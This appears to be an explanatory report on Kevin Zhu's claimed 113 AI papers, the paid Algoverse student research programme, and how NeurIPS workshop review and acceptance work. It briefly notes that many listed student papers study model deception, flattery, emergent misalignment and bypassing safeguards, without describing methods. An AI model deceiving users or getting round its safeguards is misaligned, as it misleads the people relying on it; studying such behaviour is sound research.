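# Kevin Zhu's 113 AI papers in one year and the dispute over peer review in AI research

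## The report of 113 papers and the dispute that followed

Kevin Zhu, a computer science graduate of the University of California, Berkeley, founded Algoverse, a company that teaches AI research to high-school and college students for a fee and expects them to submit their work to conferences. On 6 December 2025 the British newspaper The Guardian reported that Zhu claimed authorship of 113 AI papers in one year. Eighty-nine of them were on the programme that week at NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious conferences in the field, and many had Algoverse students as co-authors. Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley, told the newspaper that the papers were "a disaster". Zhu has since called the newspaper's narrative misleading. The dispute has grown into a wider argument about peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication, and whether it can cope with the number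 of papers that AI researchers now write.

### From an announcement to a public dispute

Before the dispute, Algoverse (2025) announced in a post of 27 October 2025, signed with Zhu's first name, that NeurIPS had accepted 60 papers by 230 of its students that year, up from 7 papers the year before, and that more would probably follow. Zhu attributed the growth to deeper mentorship, tighter processes and higher standards.

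In November Farid wrote on LinkedIn, "I can't carefully read 100 technical papers a year," and said he was surprised by an author who claimed to have helped research and write more than that. Landymore quotes the post in *AI "Research" Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*, an article for the technology site Futurism, and credits Farid with stirring up the debate. The Guardian published its interview with Farid, along with the figures of 113 and 89, a few weeks after the post.

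Eleven weeks later, on 20 February, General (2026) retold the story in *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers* for NextShark, an Asian American news site. General repeated both figures and emphasised the range of subjects, from locating nomadic herders in sub-Saharan Africa to evaluating skin lesions and translating Indonesian dialects. General cited researchers in those areas, who said that each normally requires specialised knowledge, carefully chosen data and repeated experiments, and that such work at scale takes years. General also quoted Zhu's LinkedIn page, where Zhu advertises "100+ top conference papers in the past year" and citations by OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and several universities.

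General writes that the criticism "has intensified", but the article names only one critic, Farid, and General credits his "disaster" remark to the interview with The Guardian. The others are "academics", "researchers" and "observers". The February article is therefore weak evidence that anyone new had examined the papers, and treating it as a second, independent finding against Zhu would count Farid's criticism twice.

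Users of r/MachineLearning, a Reddit forum for people who work in the field, discussed Zhu's profile on OpenReview, the website on which most AI conferences and workshops collect papers and reviews. The profile listed 158 publications and 468 different co-authors, according to *Algoverse AI Research*, a blog post by pickuma about the thread. The 158 is a total for the whole profile, so it does not conflict with the 113 that Zhu claims for one year. Pickuma estimates that even prolific senior researchers typically publish 10 to 20 papers a year, mostly with a stable circle of students and collaborators. A company that takes in one cohort of students after another will accumulate co-authors whoever does the work, so the number of co-authors is less significant than it looks. More seriously, commenters also alleged errors in individual papers.

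Pickuma dates the thread to late 2025, but other evidence suggests it probably appeared in May 2026. Neither Landymore in December nor General in February mentions the thread or the profile, though both were gathering criticism of Zhu and the figure of 468 co-authors would have suited either article. The blog post was online by 19 May 2026, which is consistent with a quick response to a thread from earlier that month. Pickuma may have confused the thread with Farid's LinkedIn post and the newspaper report, which are both from late 2025.

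Zhu answered critics at length on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. He replied as Algoverse's founder in the comments on *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide from April 2026 or later that recommends, among other things, a free Algoverse fellowship. A reader there had objected that Algoverse was "basically a pay-to-play program", linked to The Guardian's report, and asked whether paying for a route to publication was normal in AI research.

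### What Farid alleged

According to his contributor's page at the magazine Inference, Farid holds a joint appointment at Berkeley in Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences and in the School of Information. Zhu studied at Berkeley. According to General, he finished high school in 2018 and began publishing soon afterwards. Zhu writes in his biography on the Algoverse website that he taught more than 3,000 Berkeley students, mainly in algorithms courses, and then worked as a software engineer at Palantir and in machine-learning research at the investment firm Citadel, at Goldman Sachs and in a Berkeley laboratory.

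Farid's plainest charge is that Zhu "could not have possibly meaningfully contributed" to the papers. He bases this mostly on their number. Publishing 113 papers in a year means more than two a week, and Farid doubts that he himself could read that many carefully, let alone help write them. But Zhu might have contributed only a little to each paper and still met the standard for authorship, depending on what that standard is.

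He also said he was "fairly convinced" that "the whole thing, top to bottom, is just vibe coding". Vibe coding is recent slang for describing a program to a language model in ordinary words and accepting the code it returns, often without reading it closely. The risk may be tolerable for a quick website, but in a research paper the code usually is the experiment, and a mistake in it can produce plausible results from a test that was run incorrectly. Calling a paper vibe coding therefore suggests that its authors may not know whether their own findings are true.

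The two journalists differ on what "the whole thing" refers to. Landymore places the remark directly after Farid's verdict on Zhu's papers, while General introduces it as a comment on the current system. The remark is a suspicion on either reading, and Farid does not point to a particular paper or piece of code to support it in either article.

When The Guardian asked Zhu whether AI had written the papers, he would neither confirm nor deny it. He said his teams used reference managers, spellcheck and sometimes language models "for copy-editing or improving clarity". This does not quite answer Farid's charge, because his phrase, taken literally, is about code rather than prose.

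Much of what Farid told the newspaper was about AI research in general. He called the rush into the field a "frenzy" and said that he now advises his students to stay out of it. He thought an average reader had no chance of understanding the scientific literature, because the ratio of signal to noise is "basically one", meaning that there is as much noise as signal. This wider complaint also gave Zhu a defence.

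### Zhu's reply

On LessWrong, Zhu distinguished the free fellowship in the guide from the course that students pay for, and defended the course fee as paying for mentoring, advice and computing power. He agreed with his critic that the quality of accepted conference papers is a real problem across the field. But he wrote that submissions had exploded everywhere and that his own papers were "a rounding error" in that growth. This was one reason he thought The Guardian's narrative was misleading, and he offered to explain others. He said his papers had been held to the same standard as everyone else's. He added that he did not control that standard and would be happy to see workshops and conferences raise it.

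He has a point about the totals. According to Landymore, NeurIPS received fewer than 10,000 papers in 2020 and more than 21,500 in 2025, and 113 papers is about 0.5% of the 2025 figure. The comparison is rough because Zhu's papers were spread across several venues, while the NeurIPS figure covers a single conference. Reviewers would have been about as overworked if Zhu had published nothing that year.

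The defence is weaker at the level of a single workshop. Another commenter went through the papers of one NeurIPS workshop in 2025 and found Zhu's name on 10 of 223, or 4.5 percent, adding that there might be more because Algoverse's rules make listing him optional. The same commenter asked whether it was awkward to agree that something needs fixing "while turning it into a business". The size of the field also has no bearing on Farid's charge about authorship, since a paper can carry the name of someone who did little for it no matter how many others are published that year.

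### How AI research reaches publication

Understanding Zhu's remark about the bar requires some knowledge of how AI researchers publish. Most sciences publish mainly in journals, but AI, like much of computer science, publishes mainly through conferences, largely because they are faster. A conference has a fixed deadline and announces its decisions a few months later, while a journal may spend a year or more on rounds of revision. The leading conferences publish accepted papers as proceedings, and employers and admissions committees treat a paper there much as biologists treat an article in a good journal. AI also has journals, but researchers who publish in them still want the conference audience. For its meeting this December, NeurIPS (2026) reserved space for 88 papers from three journals, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, to make them more visible.

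The three most prestigious conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). All three cover machine learning in general. NeurIPS meets each December, ICLR usually in spring and ICML usually in summer. The 2026 NeurIPS meeting opens on 6 December in Sydney, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). When one conference rejects a paper, the team often revises it and submits it to the next.

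Researchers often post a paper online as a preprint, usually on the arXiv server, before any peer review. Others can read and cite it from that day. In General's article, Farid and other academics caution against reading much into early citations like those on Zhu's LinkedIn page, because they can come before anyone has independently tested the findings.

The authors then submit an anonymous copy to a conference, usually through OpenReview. If the paper breaks a rule, such as those on length or anonymity, the organisers may reject it without full review (a "desk rejection"). Otherwise several reviewers score it and write comments, and the authors have a week or two to respond. An area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees a group of papers, weighs the scores against the authors' response and recommends acceptance or rejection. The programme chairs, who run the whole selection, make the final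 decision. Most successful authors present their work on a poster, and a few give a talk.

The reviewers are other researchers. General notes that they are typically unpaid volunteers and often have several papers to judge under a strict deadline. Landymore adds that NeurIPS now relies on PhD students to help with the large number of submissions. An area chair cannot read every paper in depth and so depends on the reviewers. In an interview with AIhub, an AI research news site, advocates of reform proposed that authors score their reviewers, partly to give area chairs more information about the quality of the reviews. They conceded that reviewers might respond by writing overly positive reviews.

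The main track is the part of a conference that publishes fully reviewed papers in its proceedings. A workshop is a one-day meeting attached to the conference, with its own organisers and reviewers and usually lower standards for acceptance.

NeurIPS's organisers choose the workshops, and the people who run each workshop choose its papers. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, after sending each proposal to at least two reviewers. It typically lets each workshop issue its own call for papers. Wang (2026) announced one of the 102, *AI-Native Academia*, as a meeting in Atlanta on authorship, peer review and the governance of conferences under AI. In everyday speech, a paper at any NeurIPS workshop is a paper "at NeurIPS", and the papers on Algoverse's list of October 2025 were workshop papers.

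A judgement of the case depends on four questions that Farid's interview and Zhu's reply leave open. The first is what the students, their mentors and Zhu each did for the papers that carry his name. The second is what review the 89 papers had passed to get on the NeurIPS programme, and how hard it was to pass. The third is how good the work is, which a publication count cannot show either way. The fourth is why the reviewers and organisers let the work through, if Farid is right that much of it is poor.

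## How the Algoverse programme turns student projects into papers

Algoverse produces papers by running many small research teams at once. Each team has its own mentor and follows the same 12-week timetable. The company describes most of this process on its website in enough detail to estimate how much work goes into a paper and who does it.

### From application to submission

The application takes about five minutes, according to Borderless, a website that lists programmes for students. Applicants describe their academic background, write short essays on research interests and upload a résumé. They need some Python experience but no research experience. General writes that the company works mainly with high-school students, though it also admits undergraduates and people working in industry.

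*AI Research Program*, Algoverse's page advertising the course, lists a fee of $3,325, including computing costs. Algoverse puts each student in a team of three or four with one mentor. The teams meet online twice a week, and students should expect to spend five to ten hours a week on the programme. For 2026, the company scheduled three cohorts starting between January and March and four between May and July.

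A team begins by looking for a research question. One college student recalls that the team read several papers on language models closely and noticed a lack of lightweight remedies for the "lost-in-the-middle" problem, the tendency of models to overlook information in the middle of a long text. Another former student, probably from the same team, says they tried inserting "pause tokens", extra symbols without content, to make the model spread its attention across the whole text.

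The students then write the code and run the experiments with the mentor's help. The college student especially valued quick advice when a bug had stopped the team's progress. Mentors also help draft and submit the manuscript. The 2025 Student Research Workshop at NAACL, a conference on language processing, accepted this team's paper. Reviews often arrive after a cohort has finished, and Algoverse lets students keep messaging mentors on Slack for help, whenever the mentors are available.

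At the advertised five to ten hours a week, each student works 60 to 120 hours over twelve weeks. The total for a paper ranges from 180 hours, for three students at the lower rate, to 480 hours, for four at the higher one. One person working 40 hours a week would need between four and a half and twelve weeks to match that. The weekly hours probably include the 90-minute Sunday lecture, which would leave 126 to 408 hours for the project itself. Some students worked longer than advertised, and one remembers "late nights coding together".

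Students can run a small experiment on an existing language model in a few hundred hours, even if they must learn the methods as they go. That is very little time for a subject such as locating nomadic herders or assessing skin lesions, on which the researchers General cited would expect to spend years.

Algoverse gives the work on each project to the students and their mentor and sets out no task for Zhu. He has helped some teams directly. One former student thanks "Kevin and Sean" for answering the group's questions "at pretty much any hour of the day" and for guidance that led to results. Sean is probably Sean O'Brien, a doctoral researcher whom Algoverse lists as a principal investigator, the title universities give to the scientist in charge of a project. Zhu could give that kind of attention to a handful of teams, but it would be much harder with the dozens that now submit papers each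 year. According to the LessWrong commenter, those teams do not have to list him as an author.

### What the success rates count

In December 2025, Algoverse reported on its home page that 15 of its 22 teams from autumn 2024 and 14 of its 20 teams from winter 2024 had a paper accepted. Together, that is 29 of 42 teams, or 69%. Algoverse still listed the results for spring and summer 2025 as pending, although it had already announced 60 NeurIPS papers for the year.

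Algoverse calls its results "comparable" to those of established research institutions, which it says typically get 30–50% of their submissions to top conferences accepted. The comparison is misleading in two ways. Algoverse counts workshop papers as acceptances, while the rates it quotes are for the conferences themselves. It also reports the share of teams that succeed, while a conference's acceptance rate is the share of submissions accepted. A team rejected by one venue can try another, and it counts as a success once any venue accepts its paper. If every submission had an independent 40% chance of acceptance, 64% of teams would succeed within two attempts and 78% within three, though their papers would be no better than those of a team that tried once.

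The NeurIPS totals also mix different kinds of acceptance. Six of the seven papers from 2024 were at workshops, as the headline of Algoverse's October announcement said (Algoverse, 2024). The seventh was in a competition for high-school students that NeurIPS held for the first time that year. Algoverse, which announced this acceptance in *Congratulations to our students for their acceptance to NeurIPS High School Track* (2024), put the competition's acceptance rate at about 5%. NeurIPS reported that the organisers chose 21 of 330 projects to spotlight, which is a little over 6%. The competition was selective by either figure, but all the entrants were high-school students.

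A year later the company dropped the word "workshops" from its headline and wrote that NeurIPS had accepted 60 unique papers. The list below the headline groups them under 24 workshops. It has 63 entries but only 54 different titles, because nine papers appear under two workshops each. The company called the list "ongoing", so it may not yet have added the other six.

The growth since 2024 may have come from adding teams rather than from the higher standards that Zhu credits. A company that recruits twice as many teams will get about twice as many papers even if their quality stays the same. To show that standards had risen, Algoverse would need to publish how many teams submitted to NeurIPS each year. Borderless quotes later success rates of 68–73%, which are close to those of 2024 and suggest that the company grew mostly by adding teams.

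### What the fee buys

At the list price, 230 students would pay $764,750 for one place each. This is the most that the 2025 student authors would have paid, because Algoverse gives scholarships and some of them may have come through its free fellowship. The total also differs from the company's revenue, because it leaves out every student whose paper did not reach NeurIPS and assumes that students in 2025 paid the price advertised for 2026. Algoverse must also pay its mentors and computing bills from its revenue.

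A team of three or four students paying full price brings in between $9,975 and $13,300, and most of that could easily go on mentoring. ProPublica, investigating similar programmes, spoke to a doctoral student who had earned $150 an hour as a mentor at one company and $200 at another. At those rates, a team's fees would buy about 50 to 89 hours of mentoring, with nothing left for computing or lectures. Algoverse may pay less and get more hours. Still, the students probably put in most of the hours behind a paper, even where the mentor supplied the decisive ideas.

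Students also pay for computing power. Experiments on language models usually need graphics processors, which school pupils rarely have at home and which are expensive to rent.

The third is a credential. Algoverse advertises that its programme improves students' "prospects for admission to top universities". It reports that two of the four students behind *Semantic Self-Consistency*, a 2024 workshop paper, got into Stanford after presenting it at NeurIPS. In a footnote, it adds that another already had a college place when the project began and that the fourth lived in Germany, so readers can infer that everyone who might have applied to Stanford got in.

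Elsewhere Algoverse writes that the paper, together with a citation by OpenAI, "helped" one of the two students win places at Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania and Caltech. That may be true, but an applicant admitted to three such universities probably has excellent grades and other strengths, and might have been admitted without the paper. Students who take a research course on top of their schoolwork are already unusually ambitious, and most of their families can afford the fee. Algoverse also chooses which students to advertise. Its October 2025 post lists Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon among the places where the previous year's authors went, but does not give the number who applied there and were rejected.

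A fair test would compare Algoverse's students with similar ones who did not take the course, such as applicants who were accepted but could not attend. The industry has relied on weaker evidence. Lumiere Education, another company that sells research mentoring, surveyed its former students and found that 9.8% of those who applied to Stanford or an Ivy League university in one year got in. ProPublica noted that this was well above the universities' overall admission rates, but that this did not prove research was the reason.

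Apart from admissions results, an Algoverse student won $25,000 from the Davidson Fellowship, an American award for young people, for work done in the programme. By Algoverse's count, the fellowship chose 20 winners from more than 1,200 applicants. The award is outside recognition for one project, but it is not evidence of the quality of other teams' work.

### The trade in research for teenagers

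Algoverse belongs to an industry that ProPublica's Daniel Golden and Kunal Purohit investigated in 2023. They found at least 20 online programmes, together serving at least 12,000 high-school students a year. Most families paid between $2,500 and $10,000, so Algoverse's current fee is towards the lower end. The typical programme lasted 10 to 15 weeks and paired a student with a paid academic mentor. Companies urged students to finish and publish a paper regardless of how the research had gone, and some employed "publication specialists" to find somewhere to publish it.

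Finding an outlet for student papers was seldom hard. High-school work made up 85% of the articles in the *Journal of Student Research*, which charged authors $250 in fees, plus $300 for a faster review. Four of the eight listed reviewers ProPublica contacted said the journal had never asked them to review anything. The journal's founders replied that some reviewers had forgotten agreeing to serve and that others worked in fields with few submissions. They also said papers needed little editing because good mentors had guided the work.

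The reporters also found an arrangement similar to Zhu's. In 2022 the journal published a special edition of work by 19 students of Athena Education, an Indian company. Athena's head of research at the time co-authored 10 of the projects.

Unlike most of these companies, Algoverse has its teams submit papers to workshops that it does not own and that professional researchers organise and attend. Scholar Launch founded and funded the *Scholarly Review*, a journal that published papers by Scholar Launch clients, without telling readers of the connection. Acceptance of an Algoverse paper at a workshop is therefore more independent evidence of quality than publication in such a journal, even if workshops have lower standards than the main conference.

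Not every programme promised publication. Pioneer Academics, the oldest of them, accepted 37% of its applicants and told them not to count on a journal article. Oberlin College gave academic credit for Pioneer's courses. Pioneer's co-founder, Matthew Jaskol, thought the push to publish "leads young scholars astray".

A case from this summer shows what that pressure can lead to. Retraction Watch's *Princeton student says she did not conduct the experiments* (2026) is about a student who withdrew a journal article based on work from her school years. She said she had never carried out the experiments in it and described them as a proposed procedure with calculated results. She regretted that the article had not made this clear and said that mentors had pressed her to publish quickly. Kevin Patrick, who investigates suspect papers, blamed the "adults in the room" and the incentives that college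 admissions create. The case has no known connection with Algoverse, and it involved a materials journal rather than an AI workshop.

### How admissions offices weigh the papers

Universities give applicants credit for research, which is why families pay for it. Harvard said in a court filing that "evidence of substantial scholarship" can raise an applicant's standing. In 2022 the admissions dean at the University of Pennsylvania said nearly a third of the students it had accepted had done academic research at school. MIT asks applicants whether they have published their research, and where.

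Few of the people who award this credit read the papers closely. ProPublica found that the first reader of an application typically spends ten minutes or less on the whole file and notes any publication without opening it. Jon Reider, a former admissions officer at Stanford, said that these readers are usually young humanities or social-science graduates who cannot tell whether a scientific paper is new or meaningful. They are unlikely to know how a NeurIPS workshop differs from the conference's main track, so Algoverse's habit of shortening "a NeurIPS workshop" to "NeurIPS" could make a real difference to an applicant.

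Some universities rely on the mentor instead. MIT's dean, Stuart Schmill, said that his office gives more weight to the mentor's recommendation than to the research, and that even paid mentors are fairly honest. An anonymous Ivy League admissions officer was less trusting and compared paid mentors to expert witnesses in a trial. When Princeton was considering an Egyptian applicant who had studied with Lumiere on a scholarship, an admissions officer phoned her mentor, who compared her to a first-year graduate student. She got in. Her case suggests that a programme can help a student through the recommendation as well as the paper.

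After ProPublica's report, an admissions columnist at Inside Higher Ed compared the paid programmes to the "side door" of Rick Singer, the consultant behind the 2019 American college bribery scandal, except that the programmes do not appear to be illegal. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, describes how Caltech has since begun testing applicants on their research, starting with those applying in autumn 2025. Students who submit research upload it to an AI chatbot, which interviews them about it on video, and faculty members review the recording. Caltech's admissions director, Ashley Pallie, said the purpose was to ask, "Can you claim this research intellectually?" Kaleem and Gecker (2026), in *How AI is being used in the college admission process*, liken the interview to a doctoral dissertation defence.

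An interview like this should identify students who put their names on a paper without contributing to it. It should also help Algoverse students who did the work, since they could explain their experiments regardless of what an admissions officer thinks of workshops. It is less useful for judging how much a mentor shaped the project, because a well-taught student can explain someone else's idea well.

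### Zhu's case for the programme

Zhu compares the tuition he charges to that of a master's degree on a smaller scale, since both pay for teaching and guidance. The comparison is reasonable for the teaching. The principal investigators the company lists include doctoral researchers at several universities, an assistant professor, and researchers at Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and people with such qualifications are usually paid for their work. However, a university pays its own staff to examine its students, while Algoverse sends its students' work to volunteer reviewers. These reviewers are more independent, but they do part of the work behind the credential without pay.

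Zhu's main argument for Algoverse is that it widens access to research. University laboratories have few places for beginners, and Zhu says that at Berkeley he saw these go disproportionately to students from privileged backgrounds, many from expensive private schools or the San Francisco Bay Area. High-school students and undergraduates at less famous universities often could not get a place. He says that Algoverse charges a fraction of what competitors such as Veritas AI do, offers substantial scholarships, and has helped students from Egypt, Nepal and Ethiopia who would otherwise have had no such opportunity.

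Free alternatives are scarce. The Research Science Institute, a free summer programme at MIT, admits 80 to 100 of about 3,000 applicants, according to InGenius Prep's *The Pre-College ROI Project, Issue 2*. InGenius Prep sells admissions counselling and has ties to Scholar Launch, so it benefits if free places look hard to get. Even so, an acceptance rate of about 3% means many able students are turned away.

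Whether Algoverse makes access to research fairer depends on who would otherwise have done it. Students without connections whose parents can pay $3,325 gain a chance that used to go mainly to the well connected, but those whose parents can't pay and who don't win a scholarship now compete for college places against more applicants with papers. Schmill conceded that the chance to do research is "not offered equitably" to students, yet MIT still invites them to submit their research. Knowing what share of Algoverse's students have scholarships would help answer the question. Pioneer disclosed that 13% of its students had full need-based scholarships, but Zhu gave no such figure. He said he did not know how best to measure his programme's effect across incomes, but was confident that it had helped a significant number of the least privileged students.

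The "pay-to-play" objection does not apply to the AI Safety Fellowship, which is free to students and funded by philanthropic organisations. Zhu added that much of the paying students' research also concerns AI safety, because Algoverse steers students with a general interest in AI towards subjects such as interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The October 2025 list supports his claim. Eight papers, the largest group, went to an interpretability workshop, and many of the others deal with deception, flattery or attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

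## What the 89 acceptances were

The 89 papers were almost certainly workshop papers, with at most a few exceptions. The best evidence is the list of NeurIPS papers that Algoverse published on 27 October 2025, almost six weeks before The Guardian's report. The list grouped its 63 entries by workshop and had no heading for the main track. Algoverse is unlikely to have left out a main-track paper, because NeurIPS (2025) had already announced its paper decisions in a September newsletter. The company marked its workshop "spotlights" on the list, so it would surely have advertised a main-track acceptance, which is harder to get. NeurIPS also asks workshops not to present papers from the main conference, so the listed papers should not have been in the main track as well.

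Most of the 24 headings match workshops on NeurIPS's San Diego schedule, but whoever compiled the list seems to have guessed some full names from abbreviations. "Entity Reasoning", with seven papers, is the First Workshop on Efficient Reasoning. One of the seven, *Inference-Time Chain-of-Thought Pruning with Latent Informativeness Signals*, has that workshop listed as the venue on its preprint page. "Generalization and Process Control in Generation" is probably GenProCC, a workshop on generative AI for creative work.

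### From 60 papers to 89

Algoverse counted 60 papers in October, and The Guardian's figure in December was 89. Part of the difference could come from double counting the nine papers listed under two workshops each. *StealthEval*, which proposes a way to make tests of language models more reliable, is under both "Regulation and Responsible ML" and "Reliable ML". *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* was at one workshop on interpretability and another on how neural networks represent information. If the six papers missing from the list were at one workshop each, the 60 papers had 69 workshop appearances, so counting appearances instead of papers would account for 9 of the 29 extra acceptances.

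Later decisions probably account for only some of the other 20. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025*, by Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou, required workshops to notify authors by 22 September, with no extensions, five weeks before Algoverse published its list. The exception was Mexico City, the conference's second site, for which NeurIPS was still inviting workshop proposals in September. NeurIPS held eight workshops there on 30 November and 1 December, including ones on trustworthy models, vision-language models and languages with little training data, all subjects that Algoverse teams work on. The company's October list covers only San Diego, where the workshops that accepted any of its papers took an average of 2.6 each. At that rate, Mexico City would have supplied the missing 20 only if nearly all eight workshops had accepted Algoverse papers, which is unlikely because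 one was about robots and another about AI research in Mexico.

The October list may also have been incomplete. The LessWrong commenter who challenged Zhu found his name on 10 papers at the Efficient Reasoning workshop, but Algoverse listed only seven there, a month after the workshop's decisions were due. If the company undercounted at the same rate for every workshop, its 63 entries would become 90. One workshop is little evidence for that estimate, and the close match with 89 is partly luck. Still, workshop papers alone could easily account for the 89 acceptances. Any main-track paper among them would most likely be one Zhu wrote outside the company.

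### How a paper gets into a workshop

NeurIPS first chooses the workshops. Organisers submit a proposal of up to three pages, plus two about themselves. The conference's workshop chairs appoint reviewers to assess the importance of the topic, the speakers, the organisers' experience and the plans for discussion, then decide together. For 2025, they announced the results on 4 July and suggested 22 August as the deadline for papers. NeurIPS therefore approves a workshop before most authors have submitted anything, and does not judge their research by doing so.

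The organisers then recruit their own reviewers. Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues asked them to find enough people to give every paper three reviews without anyone reviewing more than three papers. The Workshop on Efficient Reasoning managed this in 2025, when 339 reviewers wrote 831 reviews of 275 submissions, or about three per paper and two and a half per reviewer. The main track had 20,518 reviewers for 21,575 papers, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, so three reviews per paper would have required more than three from each reviewer on average. A workshop paper therefore does not necessarily get fewer or busier reviewers.

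Workshop reviewers may have less experience, however. When recruiting reviewers for 2026, the Efficient Reasoning organisers described prior reviewing experience as "a nice-to-have, but not required". The main track has also had to use less experienced reviewers as it has grown, but it has more people checking their work. In 2025 it had 1,663 area chairs, or one for every 13 papers, and 199 senior area chairs above them. When an area chair disagreed with the reviewers, the programme chairs often looked for agreement between the area chair and the senior area chair. Some area chairs won acceptance for papers that reviewers disliked, and others found serious faults in papers with high scores, which the conference then rejected. Workshops can have area chairs too, and one appears in the reviewer instructions for the Workshop on Constrained Optimization for Machine Learning. Reviewers there also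 had to hide their identities from authors and flag papers that broke the rules. But a workshop has no equivalent of the conference-wide effort to apply one standard.

Workshops also review papers faster. One workshop on reasoning in language models set a deadline of 8 September 2025 in its *Call for papers* and promised decisions by 22 September. That left two weeks to assign, review and select papers, with little time for authors to answer criticism. Main-track review takes months and includes a period for authors to reply.

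Many workshop papers are short. The Machine Learning and the Physical Sciences workshop allowed four pages and did not require reviewers to read further, according to its *Submission instructions and review process*. Other workshops accepted papers of up to nine pages. A reviewer can read four pages quickly, but the authors have less room for details that would reveal a mistake in the experiment.

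The table compares the main track with the Efficient Reasoning workshop, which differ most in how many papers they accept. The number of papers accepted at the workshop is the LessWrong commenter's count, and the other figures come from the organisers of each.

| | Main track, 2025 | Efficient Reasoning workshop, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 21,575 | 275 |
| Reviewers | 20,518 | 339 |
| Papers accepted | 5,290 | 223 |
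| Acceptance rate | 24.5% | 81% |

If the Efficient Reasoning workshop's 81% acceptance rate is close to typical for the workshops Algoverse uses, Algoverse's 69% success rate is unremarkable. An average submission to that workshop had a better chance on its first attempt. A small workshop with little room for posters may be much stricter, however. The comparison is also a little unfair to Algoverse, because its 69% counts teams that never finished a paper as failures.

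The acceptance rates also affect how surprising 89 acceptances are. Someone submitting papers of average quality would need to send about 363 to the main track to get 89 accepted, but only 110 at the Efficient Reasoning workshop's rate.

### Why workshops take unfinished papers

The low bar for workshop papers is partly deliberate. Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues described workshops as an informal setting for discussing "work in progress and future directions", and asked organisers to explain how they would discourage people from presenting finished work. Researchers can already submit a finished paper to the main track, while those with a promising early result benefit more from a day with specialists who can tell them what is wrong with it. Workshop reviewers can therefore reasonably accept a paper with a small experiment and an uncertain conclusion if it is likely to start a useful discussion.

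This suits beginners, and it means that accepting a weak paper at a workshop is less of a failure by reviewers than accepting it in the main track. Acceptance at a workshop is also weaker evidence that the results are right.

Most workshops are non-archival, so an accepted paper does not count as formally published and its authors may still publish it elsewhere. Without this rule, authors would have to choose between getting early comments at a workshop and publishing a full version later, and many would stay away. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues state in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* that all NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival and do not appear in the proceedings. The 2025 guidance asked organisers only to make their papers' archival status clear.

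One paper on Algoverse's October list has since gone through this second stage. *MISCHIEF*, which tests how well AI models match images with captions that differ only slightly, was at a NeurIPS workshop on evaluating language models. It later appeared in the 2026 proceedings of EACL, the European conference on language processing, according to Zhu's author page in the ACL Anthology, an online library of research in that field. This counts in the programme's favour, because the paper had to pass a second review at a venue that formally publishes its papers. It also shows that one project can produce two acceptances within a few months without anyone breaking a rule.

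The same goes for the nine papers at two workshops. NeurIPS's 2025 guidance warned against work already published at other conferences but had no rule against sending a paper to two workshops, though some organisers made their own. The Machine Learning and the Physical Sciences workshop desk-rejected papers if it found they had also been sent to another NeurIPS workshop, but Algoverse listed no papers there. The workshop on reasoning in language models took papers also submitted to the NeurIPS main track, as long as the main track did not publish them, so authors could use it as a fallback if the main track rejected their work.

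### Two meanings of "accepted at NeurIPS"

Workshop papers and main conference papers both appear publicly under the NeurIPS name. In 2025, workshops had to handle submissions through OpenReview or a similar system, CMT, so that NeurIPS could easily add the accepted papers to its website. Slides for the pruning paper from the Efficient Reasoning workshop are on that website under the heading ["NeurIPS 2025 Poster Presentation"]. The heading is accurate, since the paper was at a NeurIPS workshop, but NeurIPS also uses the word "posters" for the 5,290 papers at the main conference. The students named the workshop on the preprint page.

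The words "spotlight" and "oral" cause the same confusion. Algoverse marked four papers as spotlights, one of which was also an oral at a second workshop. The main conference had only 87 orals in 2025. Workshop organisers choose their spotlights and orals from a much smaller group of papers, most of which would not have got into the main track.

Researchers in the field usually know all this, and careful ones name the workshop on their CVs. Algoverse was careful in 2024, when it fairly described acceptance at NeurIPS workshops as a significant accomplishment, "especially for undergraduate and high school students". In 2025 the company told readers new to the field that NeurIPS publications "represent groundbreaking contributions", then listed workshop papers. That claim is generous even for the main track, and it is misleading as an introduction to papers at meetings intended for unfinished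 work.

Algoverse gains most from the ambiguity between workshop and conference papers, because it sells the course. Its students gain if an admissions officer mistakes a workshop paper for a conference paper. Zhu also gains, since he advertises more than 100 "top conference papers" in the past year on LinkedIn, according to the NextShark article. If 89 of his 113 papers were at NeurIPS workshops, at most 24 were full conference papers, so the claim is true only if workshop papers count. Workshop organisers benefit too, because the NeurIPS name helps attract submissions and an audience. The Efficient Reasoning organisers advertised their second workshop by citing the first one's 275 submissions and more than 1,000 attendees.

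The ambiguity also helps Zhu's critics. A reader who does not know about workshops will probably take 89 papers at one of the most prestigious conferences in AI as evidence that the field's strictest review broke down. The acceptances were a smaller achievement than Zhu's advertising suggests, and a smaller failure of peer review than such a reader would assume.

### Was it a rounding error?

Zhu defended his papers as "a rounding error" in the growth of AI research. If anything, that overstates their effect on the main track, because papers submitted only to workshops did not add to the rise in main-track submissions. Some Algoverse teams may have submitted to the main track first, but there is no public count of them.

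Zhu's share of all papers at NeurIPS 2025 is harder to calculate, because the conference's fact sheet doesn't give a total for workshop papers. There were 63 workshops in San Diego and Mexico City. If they accepted an average of 50 to 100 papers each, which is a guess, there were 3,150 to 6,300 workshop papers. Zhu's 89 would then be 1.4% to 2.8% of the workshop papers, and about 1% of all papers including the main track. That is a remarkable share for one person, though the conference would have been much the same without his papers.

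His share was larger at the Efficient Reasoning workshop, at 4.5% by the commenter's count. Algoverse lists only seven papers there, which would be 3.1%, but the company may have updated its total later. At three reviews each, ten papers took about 30 of the workshop's 831 reviews, roughly the work of 12 volunteers. A large university could also have ten papers at a workshop this size, but they would normally be split among several senior authors.

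The workshop the commenter picked had seven Algoverse papers on the October list, as did one on evaluating language models. Only the workshop on mechanistic interpretability had more, with eight. Of the 55 workshops in San Diego, 31 had no Algoverse papers and ten had only one, so Zhu's papers really were negligible for most organisers.

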